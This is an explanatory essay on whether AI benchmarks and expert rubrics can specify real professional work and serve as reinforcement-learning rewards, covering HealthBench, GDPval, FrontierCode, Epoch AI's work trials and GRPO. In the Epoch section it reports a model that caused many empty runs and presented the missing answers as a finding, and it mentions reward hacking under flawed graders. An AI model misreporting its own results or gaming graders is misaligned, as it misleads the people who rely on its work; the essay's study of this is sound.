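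A junior lawyer given a short instruction fills the gaps with what she knows about clients, but a scoring program gives no points for anything its criteria leave out, so training doesn't reward the model for including it. The model may still do so because it has learned from plenty of legal writing.

The forms overlap in practice. A rubric is itself prose that a second model has to interpret, so some vagueness remains. An exact rubric can also be wrong. If the lawyer had put the wrong cap in hers, it would have determined the scores just as exactly.

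### When a test set describes a job

For the ambitious claim to hold, a test set has to meet three conditions:

- **Sampling.** The tasks represent the work, including its rare and awkward parts, in something like the right proportions.
- **Ranking.** The grader puts results in the order that a competent client would.
- **No other route.** A model can't score high except by doing the work well.

Psychologists worked on the same problem long before AI, because they wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call such a thing a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains this idea and applies it to language models. Sampling corresponds to content validity, which means that the tasks cover every important aspect of the construct.

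Other checks look at how scores relate to each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two of them from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest model behind this is a latent factor model, in which

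score = λ × ability + error

and λ, the loading, is how strongly a benchmark depends on the ability. If scores and ability are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Two mathematics benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.72 across models. If a law benchmark correlated with them just as strongly, all three might be measuring general ability instead of mathematics.

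Such correlations can't show that a benchmark specifies the right thing, because benchmarks may share a flaw. If every test of office work came with complete instructions, scores on the tests could correlate closely even though none of the tests measured whether a model can find out what the client wants.

Correlations also don't show whether a model is good enough to do a job. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, which Brand and Burnham (2026) wrote for Epoch AI, compares three tests of professional work. In February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of projects that real clients had paid freelancers to do. Claude Opus 4.6 led on the last two, and Brand and Burnham thought it might also beat the official leader on GDPval. The results were thus similar on which model was best but very different on whether it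 could do the work. Some of the difference comes from the projects, since those in the Remote Labor Index took people 29 hours on average and mostly involve design, video or sound.

When an evaluation set serves as a specification, a model's score matters more than its rank. The most direct check is therefore criterion validity, which compares test scores with an outcome outside the test, such as whether clients accept the work. The Remote Labor Index nearly builds this check into its score. Human evaluators compare each result with the freelancer's and count it only if a reasonable client would find it at least as good. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the highest share of results meeting this standard had risen to 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5.

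### HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's attempt to specify what a good answer to a health question contains. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to develop it. Its rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, including accuracy, completeness and communication. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% and the later model o3 scored 59.8%. On a harder subset of 1,000 conversations, they scored 0.0% and 31.6%.

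A newer set, HealthBench Professional, tests how well models help clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that in April 2026 a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0 and the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. By July, LLM Reference's tracker *HealthBench Professional* listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. OpenAI built both sets and uses them to guide the development of its products. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* uses scores on both sets to report progress in the free version of ChatGPT.

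HealthBench Professional overrepresents hard conversations instead of sampling clinical work in proportion. About a third of its examples come from physicians who were trying to make models fail, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, as *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) notes. Suppose hard conversations make up 10% of real use, and a model scores 30 on them and 80 on the rest. Its average in real use would be 75. If hard conversations made up 35% of the set, its score would fall to 62.5. Oversampling hard conversations makes sense for finding weaknesses, but the resulting score doesn't measure the quality of a typical answer.

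The physicians' 43.7 is harder to interpret, because physicians also wrote the rubrics. Doctors may often fall short of what other doctors would like to see, or the rubrics may reward points that a competent doctor would leave out of a reply to a colleague. A rubric gives credit for each point an answer covers, and a model can very easily cover more points. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length, which reduces this advantage, but the adjustment treats useful and useless extra sentences alike.

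Results from China show how much the human baseline can vary. *MedRealMM* (2026) tested models on real online consultations, many of which depend on images, and also scored the doctors' original replies. Other physicians who took the time to write careful answers scored higher than both the original replies and the strongest model. The physicians in OpenAI's comparison also had plenty of time, so haste can't fully explain why the results differ. The two sets have different cases, languages and rubrics, all of which affect whether a model scores better than doctors.

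An average score also doesn't measure reliability, which matters because a patient with chest pain could get one of the bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third below the average, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

### GDPval

GDPval takes nearly the opposite approach to grading. It relies on experts to compare finished work, rather than on a written description of a good result.

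*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and reviewers checked each task about five times. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client, using a price list and international health standards.

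For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which came from a human professional. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because a model's output sometimes revealed which model had produced it (Grok's occasionally named Grok as the author). In the original tests, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties).

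The sampling is unusually systematic, but it covers less work than the number of occupations suggests. The published tasks cover 26 of the 41 broad work activities in the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each job, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. They also excluded work that requires much tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people, and almost every office job probably requires at least one of these.

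The remaining tasks come with more detailed instructions than most work does. To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Kourabi and Patel also think the set is skewed towards unusually specific digital work.

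People also disagree about which work a set should sample. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing subjects by their share of GDP, because the strongest models will matter most in a few fields and cost too much for many ordinary tasks. Its benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and cybersecurity. Neither approach is wrong in itself. A government planning for changes in employment and a laboratory choosing what to train on want different samples, so the people building a test set first have to decide which work it should specify.

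Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what the experts had in mind when they compared finished work. The comparison should bring them close to a client's view, since clients also choose between finished products, but the experts may have reacted to the work's appearance instead. Appearance does affect their preferences. Experts preferred GPT-5's work about five percentage points more often after it was given a general prompt to check its layouts, some changes to its tools, and a step that picked the best of four attempts.

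A win rate also counts all losses equally, though some would matter much more to a client than others. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% were "catastrophic", a label for mistakes such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

This way of grading takes a lot of expert time. For each model, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 across the published set, and each took an expert more than an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate the experts. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but the researchers do not consider it a full substitute.

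### When experts disagree

Two of GDPval's human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A simple model shows what this does to the scores. Suppose that one of two pieces of work really is better, that ties never happen, and that each expert independently picks the better one with probability q. The chance that two experts agree is

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, which gives q ≈ 0.82

A model that did better work than the professional on every task would then win only about 82% of the comparisons, and a model that never did better work would still win 18% because of the same noise. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they judged the model's work to be better in 23% of their ratings.

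Physicians disagree about as often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The paper describes this disagreement as a ceiling on performance, since no answer can satisfy two physicians who want different verdicts.

Agreement figures need some care, because people can agree often just by approving nearly everything. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan, pairs of clinicians reviewed criteria that another physician had already checked. They agreed 93.7% of the time, nearly always that a criterion had no problem. If the two were equally strict, each approved about 96.8% of the criteria, and two people who approved that many at random would agree

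0.968² + 0.032² ≈ 0.94

of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that subtracts this chance agreement, is therefore close to zero. The paper sensibly treats the high figure as a sign that the first physician did a good job, and not as evidence that the reviewers judge alike.

Some disagreement comes from loose wording, and a better rubric would reduce it. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, two groups of physicians graded the same answers from 23 model runs. The hard cases were often answers that seemed plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should go to an emergency department. One physician gives credit for what the answer implies, while another wants it stated. Criteria as specific as "states the temperature at which to seek emergency care" would settle most of these disagreements. Graders may agree more easily on faults than on merits.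 In *MedRealMM*, chance-corrected agreement between physicians and a GPT-5 grader was 0.92 on criteria for faults and 0.77 on criteria for good points.

Better wording doesn't help when experts want different things. One doctor may prefer to reassure an anxious patient first, and another to list every warning sign. A developer has to choose what the specification means in such cases, and each option has drawbacks.

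The developer can adopt one expert's view, as with the lawyer's rubric, and the model will learn her preferences along with the law. Or the developer can keep only what several experts endorse. One version of HealthBench does this, using 34 criteria that at least two physicians validated. The seven models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 82.6% and 92.8% on it, compared with 32.0% to 59.8% on the full set. Models apparently already covered the points that physicians agreed on, so restricting the test to those points left little room to distinguish between models.

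GDPval scores models by expert vote. If the experts disagree because of taste rather than mistakes, a win rate of 60% means roughly that 60% of such experts would choose the model's work. This is useful to someone selling the model to many clients, but the model can't learn from it what a particular client wants. A model that asked the client would often do better than one that had learned the average preference, but a test with a single fixed instruction doesn't allow questions.

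### Code that passes its tests

Code can pass every test and still be code that nobody wants, even though programming should be the easiest case for the claim because programmers have used tests as specifications for decades. For example, a patch might fix a date-handling bug by copying 200 lines from another file and changing one of them. The patch would pass the tests, but the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, would reject it because the next person to fix a date bug would have to fix it in two places.

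In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, made the maintainer's decision the standard for each change: "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The model works alone on a real issue in an open-source project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader in version 1.1 runs tests that the model hasn't seen and applies a rubric written by a maintainer. The rubric covers whether the code behaves correctly, leaves other functions intact, is clean and follows the project's conventions. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks, says it has too little information to give a verdict on this one.

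Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 with the same aim. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models it compared.

Tests may still be able to specify good code. The older tests specified what the code should do but not how maintainable it should be, and FrontierCode turns many of the maintainers' objections into criteria. That supports the modest claim and, to a lesser extent, the ambitious one, since it shows that the maintainers' unwritten standard can be at least partly written down. But someone who knew each project had to write the criteria, and a convention in one project may be a fault in another. The score also only predicts what maintainers would do. A stronger check would be to submit the highest-scoring changes to the projects and count how many the maintainers accept.

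### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI ran a test closer to employment, which grew out of an earlier experiment, *How close is AI to taking my job?* In that experiment, an Epoch researcher tried to hand his own tasks to AI agents, and every attempt failed. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

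*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. The paper still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

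In November Epoch repeated the trial with six newer models, and none met the standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Yet two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

The trial is small, covers one organisation and is stricter on models than a job is on a new employee, who can ask questions and gets comments on a first draft. Epoch also dropped a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will understate how much of Epoch's work they can do.

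Still, the result counts against treating high benchmark scores as a description of a job. It counts less clearly against treating evals as specifications, because Epoch's standard for employees was itself a written rubric, which the models didn't meet. They failed mostly on open-ended work, where benchmarks have the fewest tasks, as Foody would predict.

The slogan can't be tested if every failure counts as proof that the specification was missing a criterion. It then means only that a test which captured everything would capture everything. To defend the ambitious version, someone has to claim that it is practical for experts to find the missing requirements, write them down so that a grader applies them as intended, and get most of them before the job changes. Epoch's charts and the maintainers' rubrics are evidence that this sometimes works. The misread experiment is a harder case, because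 the model had to notice that its own result was suspicious. A criterion could penalise this particular mistake, but later experiments will go wrong in other ways.

### What the liability rubric left out

Requirements are easiest to miss when the client doesn't know to ask about them. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tax tasks from a company that sells such data, includes one about a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly replied that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, which requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. But it didn't mention that she would lose the break around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale falls through and she has to start again.

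The lawyer's rubric has a similar gap. The retailer can recover more than $3.0 million only if it proves gross negligence, and its best evidence is an email in its IT manager's inbox. A careful lawyer would tell the head of legal to make sure nobody deletes it. No criterion mentions this, so a memo that omits it can still score 40 / 40 by meeting every positive criterion and avoiding the bad advice. If the rubric also included "Advises the retailer to preserve the email and related records" with a weight of +8, the same memo would score 40 / 48, or 0.833.

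Until she adds it, her rubric works slightly against the advice. Including it earns no points, and the memo loses 3 points if the addition pushes it onto a second page. Training can widen gaps like this one.

She would probably find the omission by reading several memos with perfect scores and asking whether she would send them to the client. Each memo she rejected would give her a new criterion. If rejections became rare after a few rounds and stayed rare on new disputes, she would have good reason to treat the rubric as a specification of the job. If every new dispute added requirements, the rubric would be a useful test of some memos, but she would still need to read the rest herself.

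## Evaluation sets as targets for training

A laboratory can use the lawyer's rubric both to compare versions of a model and to train them. Foody's first premise, that models will be able to saturate any evaluation, is about how much these two uses can improve a model.

### Two loops

Max Niederman, head of quality at Mechanize, describes two loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, researchers use evaluation scores to adjust the training. In the inner loop, the reinforcement learning algorithm uses task scores to adjust the model. Several teams may change the same model in parallel and then merge the results, so a team without good evaluations could make serious mistakes before anyone noticed.

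Engineers call the outer loop hill climbing. Addy Osmani's *An Engineer's Guide to AI Code Model Evals* (2025), which draws on work on the coding ability of Google's Gemini models, gives a made-up example. A model solves 30% of a set of web-development tasks. The team reads the failures, finds that the model mishandles the popular framework Next.js, and adds correct Next.js code to the training data. The score rises to 50%, and the team moves on to the next common failure. It also runs broader tests to check whether the change has damaged anything else, and it writes harder tasks once the model passes 90% of the old ones.

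In this example, the evaluation set shapes the model even if the team never trains on the evaluation tasks, because the team uses the results to decide which changes to keep and which failures to work on next.

The outer loop needs precise scores, since most changes help only a little. Suppose a model succeeds in half its attempts at each of 100 tasks. With one attempt per task, chance alone moves its score by about 5 points (one standard deviation). With 25 attempts per task, that falls to 1 point. A 4-point improvement from a training method would be hard to detect with one attempt per task and fairly obvious with 25.

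### Learning from a group of attempts

The best-documented algorithm for the inner loop is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it again for a much larger model, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

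Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

Each success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

Each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The algorithm then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the algorithm penalizes a good step in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that ruined it. The good steps become distinguishable from the bad ones only over many attempts.

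If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, even though the attempts used as much computing power as before.

Between these extremes, the amount of learning depends on how evenly the group splits. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong scores the strength of the update is the group's standard deviation. With k successes in G attempts, this is

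√(k(G − k)) / G

The standard deviation of pass-or-fail scores reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the attempts succeed. One success in 64 attempts gives 0.12, about a quarter of the maximum, so a model can learn a fair amount from a single lucky attempt.

Frontier laboratories may not use GRPO. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, forecast that they would keep using versions of PPO, an older algorithm in which a second model predicts the score and the advantage depends on how far the result differs from that prediction. The same problem arises with PPO, because once the second model has learned that a task always ends in failure, another failure matches the prediction and changes the model being trained very little.

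### Tasks at the edge of ability

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
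| 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% | 92% |

If a model gets 64 attempts per task, a task it solves 2% of the time is usually worth trying, but one it solves 0.1% of the time usually isn't. Buyers have settled on similar limits. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One also said a laboratory might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

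The formula explains the lower limit much better than the upper one. At a pass rate of 70%, nearly every group of 64 is still mixed, and the update is about 92% as strong as at 50%. Such tasks are probably dropped because the model has little left to gain from them, and the same compute could go to tasks it still fails most of the time.

The cost of compute also explains why laboratories don't simply make more attempts at harder tasks. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the average number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the pass rate. This is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 50 at 2% and 1,000 at 0.1%. At $7.50 an attempt, the figure Erdil and colleagues used for long tasks, the first useful comparison between a success and a failure would cost about $375 at a pass rate of 2% and $7,500 at 0.1%.

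But a test of 64 attempts is a rough filter. A task with a true pass rate of 2% will produce no successes in 27% of such tests, so a strict buyer will reject many usable tasks. A seller can't easily prove that a rejected task was usable, because a score of zero might mean that the task is impossible. One founder told Barber and Denain that such a task should be acceptable only if a second expert had solved it without seeing the answer.

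Many tasks in existing collections fall outside the useful range. Bay and Yearick used the recorded pass rates of 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a public collection, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all incorrect. *DAPO* (2025), a popular variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. This keeps the updates useful, but the model still has to generate the discarded attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this practice for concentrating training on tasks of medium difficulty, and makes more attempts at the hard ones instead.

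### Tasks wear out

A task's pass rate depends on the model, so the range of useful tasks changes as the model learns. During training with DAPO, the share of problems that the model solved on every attempt kept rising. In an example from software at Mechanize, Erdil says that a year earlier developers could take code from public repositories, ask a model for a small, precisely specified change, such as raising the maximum password length from 8 to 16 characters, and grade the result with the repository's own tests. Models now follow such instructions too well for these tasks to be of much use.

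Even tasks that experts write for the strongest models can lose much of their difficulty within a year. CoreCraft is Surge AI's simulation of an online shop for computer parts, in which a model does customer-support work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested the leading models in February for *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, and the best one passed 30.8% of the tasks. By November, the leaderboard on Surge AI's *EnterpriseBench* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.4%. Surge built CoreCraft for training models as well as testing them, so some of the improvement may come from laboratories training on similar tasks.

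But tasks also become useful as models improve. One interviewee recommended mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because after some training the model starts to solve tasks it had always failed. A laboratory can therefore keep tasks that are still too hard and test them again later. How many new tasks it needs depends on how widely the ones it has kept vary in difficulty and how fast the model improves.

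### Reliability and new abilities

Reinforcement learning might raise a model's score by making it more consistent at work it can already sometimes do, or by teaching it to do new work. Greater consistency alone would be enough for many evaluations. But if the model never succeeds before training, Foody's premise requires that training teach it new abilities.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly made models more consistent. Yang compared 20 published models trained this way with the models they were trained from, giving each model eight attempts at every physics and mathematics problem. Where the original models often ran out of space before answering, most of the change came from finishing within the limit. Where they had enough space, the trained models gained mainly by being right more often. Problems that the original model failed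 on all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, net of those that only the original model solved.

This test somewhat favored reinforcement learning, because it probably counted some problems as new that the original model could occasionally solve. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will fail eight times in a row 85% of the time. On the other hand, the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and 18 of the 20 had no more than 7 billion. Laboratories train much larger models, for longer and on a wider range of tasks.

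*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* suggests why studies of this question disagree. In it, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, which let them control everything the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of about that length made the models more reliable but didn't help them solve anything new, even with 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, raised the share of longer problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by up to 42%. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which were almost always too hard, did not give the same consistent gains.

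They also varied how often a model had seen an unfamiliar kind of story problem during pretraining. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve much longer problems of that kind when simple examples made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. This suggests that when a model almost entirely lacks a skill, a laboratory should show it examples before using tasks with graders. Experts could supply either, but writing examples is different work from writing rubrics.

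Results from longer, more realistic tasks seem to support Foody's view somewhat more. *KARL* (2026) reports on models that learned to search through documents to answer questions. Before one training run, the researchers removed the questions that the original model had either solved in all 16 attempts or failed in all 16. The trained model still solved some of the questions that the original had always failed. The paper presents this as direct evidence of new ability, but 16 attempts could easily miss a pass rate of 1% or 2%.

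Training can make a model much more useful even if it only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. A law firm has no use for a model that drafts a usable memo once in 50 attempts, but it may find one that succeeds 35 times in 50 very helpful. In Yang's small training run, however, rewards raised the pass rate on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once. Yang also gave the 8-billion-parameter model hints, in five different forms, about the physics behind problems it almost never solved. On new problems, the hints brought no demonstrable improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning.

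### Why ease of checking matters

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes a general rule about what models can learn. The ease of training AI to do a task, he writes, "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By easy to verify he means that:

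- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a checker needs only seconds to judge one;
- it can judge many at the same time;
- its verdicts closely follow the real quality of the solutions;
- it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks were easy to check and that models have since solved them. But he also points out that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few well-known benchmarks of that kind to compare with, and the record can't show how much of the progress came from easy checking.

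His rule also needs the condition about pass rates. Checking the combination of a safe takes seconds, but a model that has never opened it learns nothing from another wrong guess. Ranking solutions can avoid this problem. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. Google's AlphaEvolve has worked on this by proposing arrangements and keeping the best. Every arrangement that fits can be ranked by the size of its outer hexagon, so a system can improve on a bad one before it finds the best.

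Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a set of tests for a program. The lawyer spends some hours writing a rubric for what a good memo must contain, and a model can then check thousands of memos without her. On this view, experts are valuable for training because they turn work that is hard to check into work that is easier to check. Experts may still disagree with each other even when a rubric makes checking fast.

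### Turning a rubric into a reward

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, another paper from Surge AI, give a general formula for turning a rubric's verdicts into a reward:

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

The developer chooses α and β, which set how much the bonuses and penalties count. The lawyer's weighted score works similarly. Suppose the model writes two more liability memos. Memo C meets every positive criterion except the one about the engineer's email, and memo D gives the right date on a single page but little else. Neither gives the bad advice about fees. The four memos' scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.23.

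| Memo | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.725 | +0.54 |
| B | 0.475 | −0.54 |
| C | 0.900 | +1.31 |
| D | 0.300 | −1.31 |

The algorithm pushes the model strongly towards C and away from D. Without partial credit, all four memos would score zero. Partial credit matters more as rubrics get longer. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 80% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it meets all of them only 1.2% of the time. About 17% of groups of 16 attempts would then contain a perfect answer, but the share of criteria met would vary within almost every group.

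The weights matter too. A and B each meet four of the six positive criteria, so if these all counted equally, only the penalty for bad advice would separate their scores. The algorithm would get no signal that the figure A got right mattered more to the lawyer than the email B mentioned.

However, partial credit makes training more sensitive to grading errors. Suppose eight memos are equally good, and the grader gives seven of them 0.90 but misreads one criterion and gives the eighth 0.95. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the eighth memo gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only success among eight attempts. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, so such an error affects training much less.

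Surge therefore tests each criterion before using it. The criterion's author grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the model grader gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader flagged the words "his heart", so the author had to specify that alliteration meant repeated stressed consonants. Errors that this process misses allow reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the author wanted.

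Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* that a good rubric can identify a missing skill, but changing the weights won't help if no attempt in the group shows that skill. Their method temporarily prompts the model with a description of the skill, collects some better attempts, and trains the model to produce them without the prompt. The rubric thus serves partly as teaching material as well as a way of scoring. The method raised scores on scientific questions by up to 7.43 points.

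### Two experiments with expert rubrics

Surge AI, which sells rubrics and environments of this kind, ran both of the most relevant public experiments.

| | CoreCraft | ComplexConstraints |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Customer support in a simulated shop | Writing, scheduling and similar requests with many conditions |
| Model trained | GLM 4.6 (357 billion parameters) | Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) |
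| Training tasks | 1,000 | About 900 |
| Result on new tasks of the same kind | Tasks passed: 25.4% → 36.8% | Criteria met: 57.9% → 73.4% |
| Results on other benchmarks | τ²-Bench Retail: 68.7% → 76.1%; Toolathlon: 18.8% → 25.6%; BFCL Parallel: 91.0% → 95.5% | AdvancedIF: 28.2% → 36.6%; MultiChallenge: 41.1% → 51.2% |

In CoreCraft, the model can use 23 tools for tasks such as looking up orders, checking whether parts fit together and processing returns. It went through the training set once, making 16 attempts at each task. Its reward was the share of criteria met. On 150 tasks held back from training, it did about as well as GPT-5.1 and slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison favours it, because it had trained in the same shop with the same tools and, as far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, the other two had not.

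Of the other benchmarks, τ²-Bench Retail is also about customer service, but Toolathlon consists of 108 long tasks in 32 applications, from managing servers to grading coursework. The trained model solved 38 of the tasks at least once in three runs, up from 32, and 19 in all three runs, up from 10. Much of the improvement was therefore in reliability, as in Yang's comparison.

For *ComplexConstraints*, experts wrote requests with 10 to 40 criteria each. After training, the small model met almost as many criteria on new requests (73.4%) as a model from the same family that had roughly 60 times as many parameters but not this training (73.9%). All the training requests were single messages, yet some of the largest gains came in longer conversations. The small model's score rose from 23.6% to 45.7% on the part of MultiChallenge that tests whether a model keeps following earlier instructions.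 Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many conditions is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several messages.

Both results count against the strongest form of Foody's fourth premise, since training on one kind of work improved scores on others. The other benchmarks test fairly similar skills, such as using tools and following instructions, so the results don't show that customer-support training would help with tax law. AdvancedIF is also less independent than it looks. Surge AI says in its announcement of ComplexConstraints that it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, which the paper presents as a benchmark with different rubric authors.

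Neither experiment had a control to show whether the gains came from the experts' work. Surge could have trained the same model for as long on tasks or rubrics that cost less to write. The CoreCraft paper leaves such comparisons to future work, along with tests on other models and longer training. The ComplexConstraints result comes from a single training run. Mehta and colleagues compare their gain on AdvancedIF with the 6.7 points another team gained using model-written rubrics, but they acknowledge the two teams used different models and methods.

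This gap matters because reinforcement learning sometimes improves a model even with poor data. Yang cites earlier work in which a single training example produced most of the gain from a full dataset, and other work in which rewards unrelated to the right answer produced much of the usual improvement. Comparing a model before and after training therefore isn't enough to establish how much Surge's rubrics contributed, though these results don't show that the rubrics were unnecessary.

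### How far a thousand tasks go

Training on about a thousand expert tasks can improve an open-weight model by a useful amount. This is little data compared with pretraining, and it may be enough partly because the model already has most of the necessary skills and only needs to use them more consistently.

Training on few tasks can still take a lot of compute. Patel and AJ discuss an earlier case in which the Chinese company Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions and answers for one stage of training its Qwen models. The questions had to be varied, new to the model, and as hard as possible without being too hard for it. Finding them took extensive filtering and many trial attempts, so Patel and AJ call the method efficient in data but inefficient in compute. Alibaba followed this stage with a second one that covered over 20 subjects, but did not publish how many examples the second stage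 used.

The effect of another thousand tasks on a frontier model is much harder to predict. The small model in the ComplexConstraints experiment reached 36.6% on AdvancedIF, while the highest score on Mercor's AdvancedIF leaderboard is 86.7%. A frontier model would already pass many of the tasks the small one learned from, so the two would learn from different tasks and probably by different amounts. The frontier model would still fail some of the tasks, since the best model on the public ComplexConstraints benchmark met every criterion on only 40.4% of requests in June 2026.

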